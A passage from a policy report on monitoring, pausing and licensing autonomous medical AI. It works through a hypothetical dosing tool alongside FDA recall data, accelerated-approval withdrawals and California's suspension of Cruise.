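A system can get worse even if its code stays the same. Suppose the dosing tool now sends doses straight to the pharmacy, and 1% of them are wrong. That rate could rise if a clinic takes on nursing home residents, who are frailer than the people in the company's study. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this covariate shift, which means that the mix of patients changes but the right dose for any given patient does not. In concept drift, the right dose changes too. For example, if new guidelines set a lower blood-pressure target, last year's correct dose may now be too low for the same patient.

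Inputs can change too. If a clinic buys cuffs that read ten points too high, the tool will receive plausible numbers and raise doses that were already sufficient. The software may also change through an update by the company or a supplier. *Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) points out that a system can itself cause drift, because clinicians change their behaviour in response to its outputs. For example, doctors who trust the dosing tool might measure blood pressure less often, so the tool would be working from older readings.

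According to FDA Law Blog, the US quality-system regulation requires a maker to verify a released product again when its design changes, but a generative AI device can drift without any design change. The blog suggests that FDA may need to update the regulation.

### What each method detects and misses

FDA's August 2026 discussion paper describes three kinds of monitoring, according to Crowell & Moring. The maker could repeat the benchmark tests, have clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watch for signs of drift. It could also track patient outcomes and plot any of these results on a control chart, a graph with preset limits that trigger an investigation.

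| Method | Example for the dosing tool | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome tracking | Count falls, kidney injuries and strokes | Harm to patients, whatever the cause | Harm that takes years to appear or that another hospital treats |
| Sampled clinician review | Doctors check 100 doses a month | Wrong doses that the record reveals | Most rare errors, and facts missing from the record |
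| Repeated benchmarking | Run the same test cases every night | Changes in the software | Changes in patients, inputs or practice |
| Input-drift alarm | Compare this month's readings with last year's | New kinds of patient and faulty measurements | A change in the right dose when the inputs look the same |
| Control chart | Plot the wrong doses found each month | Rises too large to be chance | Any error that the reviewers missed |

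Nightly benchmarking, which Innolitics proposed in 2024, should catch a supplier's unannounced change to the model. But a locked dosing tool would get the same score every night even if faulty blood pressure cuffs were giving it wrong readings in the clinic. An alarm that detects shifts in the input data could catch those readings within days. It would also respond to harmless changes, so it is better used as a reason to review more cases than as proof of a fault.

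FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. An AI reviewer could check every dose instead of 100 a month. But if it used a model similar to the tool's, it might make the same mistakes, and doctors would still have to check a sample of its judgments.

A company can also monitor constantly but track the wrong measure. Chakraborty simulated a model that predicts patients' risk of an outcome, and gradually changed how often the outcome occurred over 12 months. The model still ranked patients well throughout, giving a patient who had the outcome a higher score than one who did not about 83% of the time. But the average gap between predicted and actual risk rose from 2 to 12 percentage points, so a doctor who treated everyone with a predicted risk above 20% would have treated many of the wrong people. Chakraborty reports that some real hospital alarms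 for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, failed similarly during the Covid-19 pandemic.

### How long it takes to notice that errors have doubled

Suppose the dosing tool's error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, and doctors review 100 randomly chosen doses a month. The company wants a test with 80% power, meaning that it detects a real doubling four times in five. It also wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The usual approximation for the number of cases is

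*n* = [1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

where *p*₀ is the old error rate and *p*₁ the new one. The figures 1.645 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For a rise from 1% to 2%, *n* is about 790, or eight months of reviews. Among 790 doses, the doctors would expect about eight errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and the company would raise the alarm at 13.

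By then, the doubling would have caused about 13,000 extra wrong doses at a national chain that sends out two million doses a year. Raising the number of reviews from 100 to 800 a month would cut the delay to one month and the extra wrong doses to about 1,700. The additional 700 reviews, at five minutes each, would take 58 hours of doctors' time a month, which such a chain could easily provide.

The number of reviews needed barely depends on how many prescriptions the tool renews, so a rule that sets a fixed percentage to review, like Utah's, is slowest to detect problems when volume is low. A 5% sample would take about 16 months to reveal a doubling at 1,000 renewals a month, but less than a week at 100,000.

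The company could also aim its reviews at the patients most likely to receive a wrong dose. Suppose a fifth of patients, such as those with kidney disease, account for four-fifths of the errors. Their error rate is then 4%, and a doubling takes it to 8%. About 190 reviews in this group would be enough to detect the doubling, and they would take two months instead of eight. But the company would miss a new fault that affected only other patients. It could reserve 20 of the 100 monthly reviews for those patients, whose normal error rate is only 0.25%. Twenty reviews are too few to detect a doubling of so low a rate, but if it jumped to 10%, the doctors would have an 88% chance of finding at least one error in the first month.

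Each widening needs its own sample. If the company added heart-failure patients and they received 2% of all doses, a random review of 100 doses a month would include about two of theirs. At that rate, the doctors would need about 33 years to review 790 doses given to heart-failure patients.

These figures hold only if doctors recognise every wrong dose they review. If they caught only half, detecting the doubling would take about 1,600 reviews, or 16 months.

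The company will also want to look at the results before eight months have passed, but frequent looks produce false alarms. Testing every month at the 5% level would give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A control chart makes false alarms rarer by using a stricter monthly limit. With a limit of four errors in 100 reviews, a false alarm should occur about once every four and a half years. If the error rate doubled, the chart would signal after seven months on average. If it jumped to 10%, the chart would almost certainly signal in the first month.

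A cumulative chart is better than an ordinary one at finding small, lasting rises in errors. It might add up the number of errors above 1.5 each month and trigger when the total reaches four. Three months with three errors each would bring the total to 4.5 and trigger it, although no single month would have reached the ordinary chart's limit.

### When the system's own action changes the outcome

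Suppose the tool predicts that a patient's potassium will rise dangerously, so it lowers the dose of lisinopril. The potassium stays normal. The patient's record doesn't show whether the lower dose prevented the rise or the prediction was wrong. If the company retrains the model on such records, the model may learn that these patients rarely develop high potassium and stop lowering their doses.

This problem exists whenever people act on a prediction, but it gets worse when the tool acts alone. When doctors must approve each dose, they sometimes choose a different one, so the company can compare patients who received the tool's dose with similar patients who did not. Once doctors no longer approve doses, every patient gets the tool's dose and nobody records what a doctor would have chosen.

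Random review can restore the independent decision. The company would pick perhaps 1% of cases at random and ask a doctor to choose a dose from the record without seeing the tool's. If the two doses differed widely, a second doctor would decide which to use before anything went to the pharmacy. The selection has to be random because doctors would miss the tool's high-confidence mistakes if they reviewed only its low-confidence cases. Like shadow deployment, this method shows how often the doctor and the tool disagree, but not which dose would have worked better.

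A comparison group of patients treated without the tool can show whether the tool is causing more harm than doctors would. Suppose the tool could serve 20,000 patients, and the company randomly assigns 2,000 of them to doctors who set doses without it. If 2% of the doctors' patients and 3% of the tool's were injured in a fall within a year, the comparison would have roughly an 85% chance of detecting the difference. A change that affected everyone, such as a hot summer that made patients dehydrated and dizzy, would raise falls in both groups, so it would not be mistaken for a fault in the tool.

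If the tool is better than the doctors, the 2,000 patients get worse care for the sake of the comparison. This objection is weak while nobody knows which is better, but grows stronger as evidence for the tool accumulates. A regulator could largely avoid it by letting clinics adopt the tool in random order and using those still waiting as the comparison group. No clinic would wait longer than a gradual launch required anyway. But the comparison would end when the last clinic joined, so the regulator could not use it to detect later drift.

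### Recalls of AI devices

FDA's recall records give some idea of how well monitoring works now. A US recall can mean a correction, such as a software patch, as well as removal from sale. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched FDA's recall database for 950 AI devices in November 2024 and found 182 recalls of 60 devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. At the end of the study, 59% were still unresolved, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

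Early recalls could mean that companies find faults quickly, or that testing before clearance missed faults it should have caught. Lee and colleagues favour the second explanation, since devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds, which Lee and colleagues suggest may reflect investors' pressure for fast launches. These devices may also have more users, and so more people to notice a fault.

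*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43 of 903 devices authorised by August 2024 had been recalled. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days (about 15 months), and for a quarter of the recalled devices it was about three years or longer. These periods show how long a fault went uncorrected only if the device already had the fault when it was authorised.

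For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, Ren and colleagues found no matching report in FDA's adverse-event database or in the safety notices of 18 European countries. The companies may have found these faults through their own checks, which would be encouraging. The search relied on device and manufacturer names, so it could have missed some reports. But an outsider using the same databases would have found no warning for these 22 devices.

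*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports that 5.8% of AI devices cleared by July 2023 were recalled, a lower rate than for other 510(k) devices. This may be because AI devices are safer, or because users notice a broken part more easily than a wrong answer from software.

### Gaps in adverse-event reports

US device makers must tell FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and about any malfunction likely to cause such harm if it happened again. FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a home glucose monitor, accounted for 63% of them. Their makers may report more diligently, and the database doesn't record how often people use each device, so these products aren't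 necessarily worse than others.

None of the reports gave the location of the event. 32% had no date, compared with about 22% for medical devices in general, and 73% did not indicate whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with about 43%. Without a location or date, FDA can't tell whether ten wrong doses came from ten clinics over a year or from one clinic on one morning, after its laboratory changed units.

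The reporting categories don't suit AI very well either. A report must describe a death, an injury or a malfunction, and 91% of the reports on AI devices described malfunctions. The only two reported deaths were of people who used the glucose monitor, and both reports indicated that the device was not responsible. If the dosing tool became slightly worse for patients over 80, no single dose would look like a malfunction, and somebody would notice the decline only by comparing many patients.

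MAUDE therefore can't provide an error rate. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* reaches the same conclusion for medical software in general, because an unknown number of events go unreported. MAUDE is still useful for learning what kinds of faults occur.

### FDA's request on real-world performance

On 30 September 2025, FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use, but set no new requirements. Its questions covered performance measures, data sources and the triggers for reassessing a device, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

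MedTech Dive reported that the more than 100 comments disagreed about who should do the monitoring. AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, argued that existing quality rules provide "robust mechanisms" and that duplicate requirements could harm both safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that locked models may not need monitoring after sale. Exempting them from all monitoring would be a mistake, because a locked model can't adapt to new patients or faulty cuffs and so remains exposed to drift that comes from outside the software.

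The American Hospital Association wanted makers to monitor their devices, with anything from periodic revalidation to continuous surveillance, depending on risk. It pointed out that some rural hospitals may not have the staff to monitor the devices themselves. The American College of Surgeons also assigned the job to vendors. Makers are better placed than hospitals to combine results from many sites, but only if the hospitals share what happened to their patients.

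Patients asked for measures that the usual reports leave out. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, wrote that people experience an AI's mistakes as extra visits and tests, or as confusion about why their care has changed. A company could count some of these fairly easily. For the dosing tool, a rise in unplanned visits in the week after a dose change might be an earlier warning than a rise in kidney injuries.

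### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 goes further than the 2025 request. In it, the agency asks whether to rely more on monitoring after sale and accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative AI device's benefits and risks. Manufacturers would be responsible for the monitoring, according to MedTech Dive, though hospitals, clinicians and insurers might have a role.

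FDA Law Blog notes that earlier FDA guidance allowed data collected after a device went on sale to settle some remaining questions about its effectiveness, but that the agency's device centre has been reluctant to allow this in practice. The blog also says that stronger monitoring may require new legal powers.

Innolitics, which helps companies bring medical AI to market, strongly supports the exchange. It argues that a premarket study tests one version in one population, months before launch, and can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. Monitoring continues after launch and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics is right about drift, which no premarket study can measure. It also claims that the exchange would give FDA more evidence, but that depends on companies' incentives. A company can't sell its product until it produces the premarket evidence, but once the product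 is on sale, bad results can only reduce its sales.

Critics can also point out that the evidence before sale is already thin. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, the vast majority of cleared AI devices have no linked prospective study of outcomes that matter to patients. Lee and colleagues want more clinical testing before sale and better surveillance afterwards. Ren and colleagues suggest that, if further research confirms the link between weak evidence and recalls, new devices should enter the market under controlled conditions until the evidence is robust. Even the technology trade group CTA, which opposes burdensome rules, concedes that there are few established protocols for monitoring generative AI in healthcare.

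Monitoring can protect patients only if someone finds a problem and acts on it in time. In the earlier stroke example, the regulator could authorise the dosing tool if it was 56% likely to be good, provided that monitoring led to a bad tool's withdrawal within three months. With 100 reviews a month, detecting a doubling of errors would take eight months, which would raise the required probability to about 77%. If withdrawal took a year, monitoring would not lower the required probability at all. The median time to recall in Ren and colleagues' data was 15 months.

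Before relying on a company's monitoring, FDA could ask for proof that it is fast enough. FDA might add simulated faults to a copy of the company's data, such as blood-pressure readings that are ten points too high, and time how long the company takes to notice them. Relying on monitoring would suit harms that appear quickly and that doctors can reverse, such as dizziness from too high a dose. It would be much riskier for harms that take years to appear, because even a careful company would see them too late.

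## Pausing, narrowing and reversing permission

Suppose the doctors who check the dosing tool's output find 16 wrong doses in a month instead of the usual eight. The company could reinstall the previous version, ask doctors to approve every dose again, stop using the tool for some patients, or withdraw it altogether. People call all four "rollback", but they solve different problems.

### Four kinds of rollback

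Restoring an earlier version of the tool fixes errors caused by an update, but not errors caused by faulty blood-pressure cuffs. Requiring doctors' approval again can help even before anyone knows the cause, provided the doctors catch a good share of the errors. Narrowing the permitted uses suits a fault that affects a known group of patients. If all the extra errors are in patients with kidney disease, for example, the company can send those patients back to doctors and leave everyone else's care unchanged. Withdrawing the tool stops all its errors, but patients also lose its benefits.

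The table shows who can order each one.

| | US device law | European Union | Utah's agreement with Doctronic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Maker; FDA can order the correction of a dangerous fault | Maker; national authority can order corrective action | Doctronic; the state can require new safeguards |
| Doctors' approval | Maker or clinic | Maker or clinic; national authority can make it a condition of sale | The state can require it, but no set result triggers it |
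| Narrower uses | Maker, usually by changing the label | Maker, notified body or national authority | The state, by a written amendment |
| Withdrawal | Maker; FDA, if serious harm or death is reasonably likely | Maker or national authority | Either side, at any time |

FDA's powers are strongest against the most dangerous products. It can order a maker to stop distributing such a device and to tell users to stop using it. After offering a hearing, it can then order a recall. It can also suspend or withdraw a premarket approval. Taking back a 510(k) clearance is harder. In 2014, a federal appeals court ruled that FDA could not simply rescind its clearance of a knee implant and should have used the formal procedure for reclassifying devices. For a milder problem, FDA would probably ask the dosing company to narrow the label and rely on the threat of stronger action.

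European national authorities have more options short of a ban, and can restrict a risky device or attach conditions to its sale. Notified bodies can separately suspend or restrict a device's certificate. If the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to medical devices from 2028, hospitals will also have to stop using a system when they have reason to think it presents a risk.

Utah has the widest formal power to withdraw permission. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement, the office or Doctronic can end the pilot at any time and for any reason, and Doctronic loses its legal protection once it receives notice. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) claims "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot" if Doctronic misses its safety benchmarks. The state has already narrowed the pilot slightly by removing one drug from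 the list, according to its slides.

But the benchmarks have no numbers, and no result obliges the state to cancel the pilot or return to an earlier phase. If phase three went badly, officials would have to decide whether the results were bad enough to act on, while Doctronic argued that they were fine. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, so officials couldn't count on federal help either.

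The termination clause also makes no provision for patients. Doctronic's list includes the heart drug metoprolol, and stopping it suddenly can cause chest pain or a heart attack. A patient who relied on the AI for renewals might have only a few pills left when the pilot ended.

### A complete rule for the dosing tool

A workable rule settles five things before anything goes wrong: what triggers it, who decides, how quickly they must act, how current patients get care, and what evidence allows the tool to resume. Suppose the dosing tool sends two million doses a year straight to pharmacies for a chain of 1,000 clinics, and doctors whom the company doesn't employ check 800 random doses a month. The rule might read:

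1. **Trigger:** Doctors must again approve every dose if the reviewers find 16 or more wrong doses in one month's 800 checks. They must approve every dose increase if the tool even once raises the dose of a patient with high potassium, which a fixed block should prevent.
2. **Decision-maker:** The software restores approval automatically. The company's medical director may add restrictions, but only the regulator may lift them.
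3. **Deadline:** Approval returns within an hour after the reviewers record the result. The reviewers send their findings to the company and the regulator at the same time, and the company tells every clinic that day.
4. **Fallback care:** Patients stay on their current dose, and pharmacies may supply it for another 30 days. Within two working days, a doctor checks everyone whose dose the tool raised in the past month. A doctor calls patients with high potassium the same day.
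5. **Evidence to resume:** The company finds and fixes the cause. The tool then proposes doses in 1,600 new cases while doctors approve each one, and the independent reviewers find no more than 22 wrong proposals. If the fault affected one group of patients, that group needs its own test.
6. **Lapse:** If the tool has not passed within six months, its permission to act without approval ends and the company must apply again.

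If the true error rate stayed at 1%, the limit of 16 would produce a false alarm about once in ten years. If the rate doubled, the limit would trigger an alarm after about two months of checks on average. A tool whose error rate was still 2% would pass the test for resuming only about 4% of the time, while one that had returned to 1% would pass about 94% of the time.

The rule restores doctors' approval instead of withdrawing the tool, because a less disruptive response is easier to trigger. A medical director who had to choose between shutting down prescribing at 1,000 clinics and waiting another month for more data would be tempted to wait.

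Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, propose a similar automatic step. In their design, a separate layer of fixed rules between a hospital's AI and its records checks each action before it happens, and a "circuit breaker" reduces the AI's autonomy when results get worse. Each workflow has a named owner and a route for referring problems to staff. If staff override the system too often, its thresholds can change, but only after clinicians review the new ones. Wu and colleagues have tested parts of the design on old hospital records but not yet in live care, so they don't know whether it makes patients safer.

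### Drugs that stayed on sale

Staged permission assumes that a regulator can take permission back when results are bad. US drug regulation has tested that assumption since 1992, when the FDA introduced accelerated approval. This lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign, such as shrinking tumours, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that the benefit is real.

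HCPLive's *Follow-Up Trials for Accelerated Approval Drugs Often Miss FDA Deadline* reports that these trials finished a median of about 3.5 years after approval, generally past FDA's deadline. Pink Sheet's *The Long And Short Of Accelerated Approval Accountability In US* mentions an antimicrobial drug that left the market with its confirmatory studies more than a decade overdue.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Only 43% of fast-tracked cancer drugs show benefits* describes 46 cancer approvals with more than five years of follow-up. After a median of 6.3 years, 63% had become regular approvals, 22% had been withdrawn and 15% remained unresolved. Only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, so the FDA must have converted some approvals without that evidence.

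Bad results did not always end a drug's approved use quickly. Tecentriq failed its confirmatory trial in bladder cancer in 2017, and FDA accepted a second trial in place of the first, according to RAPS's *Industry-wide accelerated approval review*. Its maker, Roche, gave up that use in March 2021, nearly four years after the failure. Opdivo's maker took about two years to give up a lung cancer use after two trials failed in 2018. The makers of Keytruda and Imfinzi each took about a year after bad results in early 2020.

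All four withdrawals were voluntary. Pink Sheet's *Two Years In US Accelerated Approval Withdrawals* counts 20 voluntary withdrawals in the two years from December 2020, most of them after FDA's cancer office pressed the companies.

Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, shows how long withdrawal can take when a company resists. *Makena Withdrawal?* (Brennan, 2019) reported that the drug had brought in more than $1 billion before it failed a trial of more than 1,700 women. FDA's advisers voted for withdrawal in October 2019. FDA formally proposed it a year later and completed it in April 2023, and the drug stayed on the market during the dispute.

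Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, describes research in which doctors reacted to a failed trial faster than the formal process did. Use of several cancer drugs fell while doctors could still prescribe them. An AI that acts alone would lack most of this protection, because no doctor would be deciding, patient by patient, whether to keep using it. Somebody at the clinic would have to switch it off.

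Congress reformed accelerated approval in December 2022. FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. Companies must report on the trial's progress about every six months, and FDA can use a quicker procedure to withdraw approval. Of 11 novel products that received accelerated approval in 2023, ten already had confirmatory studies under way or finished, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes*.

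FDA first used the quicker procedure on Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug. *The Role of Confirmatory Trials After Accelerated Approval* (2023) reports that a confirmatory trial found higher death rates, and that the maker asked to withdraw the drug in October 2021 but later took the request back. FDA proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and completed it in February 2024. This took about seven months, compared with two and a half years for Makena, but Pepaxto's maker had already stopped selling the drug in the United States and had less at stake.

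Becker's Hospital Review also reports that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years. Some of that fall is probably a statistical artefact, because a drug approved in 2020 can't yet have spent nine years on the market.

### How California stopped Cruise

California suspended the robotaxi company Cruise within weeks of a serious crash. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits in sequence, first for testing cars with a safety driver, then for testing without one, and finally for offering a service to the public. Cruise had reached the last step in San Francisco. In August 2023, the DMV halved its permitted fleet of 300 driverless cars after one of them hit a fire engine, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023).

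On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise car. According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), the Cruise car braked hard and stopped, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath. It travelled about 20 feet (six metres) at up to 7 mph.

Cruise met officials the next day. According to the order, the video it showed them ended at the first stop, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the second movement. The DMV learned of the movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise disputed this account and said it had shared the full video, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023).

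The California DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash and 11 days after it received the full video. Its main reasons were the car's behaviour and the missing information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023), so the company went back to the first step in the sequence. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise had to satisfy the DMV before it could resume driverless operation.

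Under the California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit*, the state's DMV normally gave 30 days' written notice before suspending a deployment permit, but it could act at once when safety required it. Cruise could demand a hearing, but under the order, requesting one would not pause the suspension. The drug Makena, by contrast, stayed on the market until the dispute over it ended. California could be so strict partly because Cruise's passengers could call another taxi that evening, whereas a patient who needs a prescription may have nobody else to ask.

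The case also shows a weakness in any trigger that depends on a company's own reports. If no other agency had told the DMV about the second movement, the suspension might have come much later or not at all. For the same reason, the dosing rule has independent reviewers report directly to the regulator.

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. Makers of self-driving cars must complete 50,000 test miles in each of the two testing phases and submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that the department can now limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions. The department can therefore respond to a problem in heavy rain without stopping the cars on dry days.

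Widening an autonomous vehicle permit in California also requires new evidence. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) lists seven kinds of change that require a permit modification, including a new level of automation and new days of operation. To modify a deployment permit for an ordinary car, the manufacturer must drive another 25,000 test miles and update its safety case, according to the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

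These distances are too short to show that a car rarely kills anyone. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a death rule out only rates above about one death per 17,000 miles, while US drivers average roughly one per 80 million miles. Most of the evidence on rare harms therefore has to come from the safety case and from monitoring after launch, which makes the power to suspend more important.

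### What makes reversal hard

A clinic that has used the dosing tool for two years may find it hard to go back to having doctors approve every dose. Two million doses a year is about 5,500 a day, and at five minutes each, approving them would take doctors about 460 hours a day. Spread across 1,000 clinics, that is less than half an hour a day per clinic. But if the chain has let those doctors go and runs its prescribing from one office, it would suddenly need 57 doctors working eight-hour days. Those doctors might also be out of practice, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggests.

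A regulator could require the chain to keep enough doctors to take over, and test this with a drill. For one day every few months, doctors at some clinics would go back to approving every dose. The drill would show whether they could take over in practice. Companies would probably resist these requirements because they would lose some of the savings that made the tool attractive.

Commercial pressure to keep a product in use grows as the product succeeds. By the time Makena failed its trial, its maker had a large business to defend. The dosing company would be in a similar position once 1,000 clinics were paying for its tool, and it would know more about the tool than the regulator did. An automatic trigger helps because it restores the approval requirement first, so the company has to argue for resuming use rather than against a pause.

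The earlier version may also no longer be available. If the tool reads doctors' notes with a supplier's language model and the supplier has retired last year's model, reinstalling the company's own old code won't restore the old system. Even a complete copy can go out of date and might, for example, misread results from a laboratory that has since changed its units. The company would need to keep the old version running in the background and test it on current cases every month. If it couldn't, its plan should name doctors' approval as the fallback instead of the earlier version.

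### Permission that expires

These difficulties all favour whoever benefits from leaving things as they are. Unless permission has an expiry date, the regulator has to collect evidence and win an argument to end it. An expiry date shifts the burden to the maker, who has to show why permission should continue and whose case is weaker if a study is late.

Utah's agreement ends after 12 months unless the office grants the one extension allowed. California's testing permits last two years, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. For driverless testing permits, however, the two years start again whenever the department approves a change to the operating conditions. A company that kept widening its tests could postpone an ordinary renewal for a long time, though it would have to submit testing data with each change.

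A strict expiry date can also harm patients. If accelerated drug approvals had lapsed after 3.5 years, about half of the confirmatory trials would still have been unfinished, and some patients would have lost drugs that later proved effective. To avoid this, a regulator might renew every approval, and the expiry date would then have little effect.

An expiry date would be easier to enforce if the dosing tool lost only its permission to act without a doctor. The tool would still propose doses for doctors to approve, so no patient would suddenly lose treatment, but the company could not offer customers the labour savings it was selling until it produced the required evidence.

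## Who should decide, and whether AI should be licensed like a clinician

Several groups of researchers want regulators to license medical AI much as US states license doctors. A new doctor passes exams, treats patients under supervision for several years, and then has to renew a licence at regular intervals. A state board can restrict or revoke the licence.

### What the licensing proposals say

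Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026), in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, propose licences for AI agents that decide on care without a clinician reviewing each case. Bergman described the process in an interview with Penn LDI, a University of Pennsylvania health policy institute. An AI would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialty exam. It would then work in a clinic while clinicians reviewed a set number of its cases. If it did well, it would get a licence for certain tasks in that setting. It might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe alone. The licence would last one or two years.

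Bergman's main reason is the shortage of doctors. Assistive tools can only help existing doctors do more, so Bergman argues that only AI working with little or no supervision could make up a shortfall of tens of thousands.

The proposals differ most on who should grant the licence. Bergman and colleagues want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the federal health department. Developers' fees would fund the office, and its certificates would bind the states. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the work among several bodies. According to Penn LDI's summary, the FDA could continue to assess the AI before release, selected health systems would run the supervised period, and state medical boards could handle discipline. Ideally, a federal board would oversee the arrangement.

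Patel and Blumenthal call their proposal "not a regulatory scheme but an oversight mechanism", as Craven (2026) reports in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*. They would accept either the FDA or a public-private board with the power to certify and decertify generative AI. Losing a certificate would stop a product only if the law, hospitals or insurers required one. Patel works for Google, which develops medical AI, so it matters who would sit on such a board.

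*Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare* (Freyer, Jayabalan and colleagues, 2025) is more cautious about replacing device law. It covers Europe as well as the United States, and treats regulation modelled on the medical professions as a long-term option. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Agents*, regulators could in the meantime extend enforcement discretion, which means accepting that a product is a device but not enforcing some of the rules for now.

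FDA's proposed competence tests also borrow from the training of doctors, but FDA would adapt them to device law, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

The case for licensing AI assumes that four things roughly true of doctors are also true of AI: examiners can judge competence from a sample of questions and cases, those who do well under supervision will do well alone, they stay the same after getting the licence, and somebody can hold the licence holder responsible.

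### Exams and uneven abilities

Examiners don't need to test whether a person can read a date correctly or notice that a record belongs to someone else, because anyone who can answer hard questions about heart failure can almost always do both. An AI's abilities are less closely linked, and a model can excel at one test and fail another, according to an article on Bressman's proposal reposted in Awesome Capital's *Should FDA require clinical licensure* (2026). The licensing exam would also exclude few models, since language models were already passing practice versions of it in 2023.

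Supporters can reply that the exam is only the first requirement and that the licence covers only tasks clinicians have checked. This answers most of the objection, but it removes much of the appeal of licensing, which researchers turned to because nobody can test every use of a general-purpose system. If each new task needs its own supervised cases, the licence works much like a device's indication. The dosing company would need new evidence for heart failure under either scheme.

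### Supervised practice and repeated errors

Suppose the dosing tool has a fault that makes one dose in 5,000 dangerous. A supervised period of 1,000 cases would probably not reveal it. A doctor who made the same error at the same rate, and set 2,000 doses a year, would make it about once every two and a half years. The tool sets two million doses a year, so it would make the error 400 times a year. A colleague may also catch the doctor's error, because doctors are prone to different mistakes, but every copy of the tool has the same fault.

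The best reply is that scale also makes the fault easier to find. Nobody would see a pattern in one doctor's occasional mistake, but 400 similar injuries in a year should stand out, and one correction would reach every clinic. This works only if clinics pool their reports and somebody recognises that the tool caused the injuries.

Bergman's licence applies to one setting, which would limit how far an error spreads but could take a lot of staff time. If each of 1,000 clinics had to review 500 cases at five minutes each, the reviews would take about 42,000 hours. Holding the full supervised period in a few very different clinics, with a shorter check everywhere else, would take less time. Some local check still seems necessary. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system, as a lesson that a vendor's good results may not hold for a hospital's own patients.

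Supervision can also make it harder to tell how safe the AI is. If reviewers correct many errors, patients' outcomes will make the AI look safer than it is, but if reviewers make its decisions worse, it could look less safe. In an August 2026 essay quoted by Medical Economics, Emanuel and three co-authors argued that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, human correction is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". Two of the co-authors, a venture capitalist and the head of a health technology company, may gain if doctors accept this, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. The regulator doesn't have to settle the argument in general, because it can require the clinic to save each of the AI's decisions before the reviewer sees it, and then have independent doctors judge both the original and the reviewed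 versions.

### Updates to a licensed model

A doctor is still the same person after passing a licensing exam, but a company can quickly replace an AI model that has passed one. If the company released four versions a year under a two-year licence, only the first of the eight versions would have taken the exam. Bressman and colleagues propose rerunning updated benchmarks every year, but annual testing would still miss most versions.

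One remedy is to tie the licence to stated conditions. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that each authorisation specify the purpose, patients, workflow and degree of autonomy, and that any material change lead to a formal reassessment. It also recommends letting someone outside the team using the AI, such as a patient body or a safety office, trigger a review. These measures would make licensing workable, but somebody would have to define a material change, which British regulators are still struggling to do under device law.

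Patel and Blumenthal's framework includes retraining as part of continuous learning, followed by recertification. The comparison with a doctor's continuing education is imperfect, because retraining can improve a model at one task while making it worse at another. A cardiologist who takes a course on new drugs rarely becomes worse at reading blood tests.

### Discipline without a person to punish

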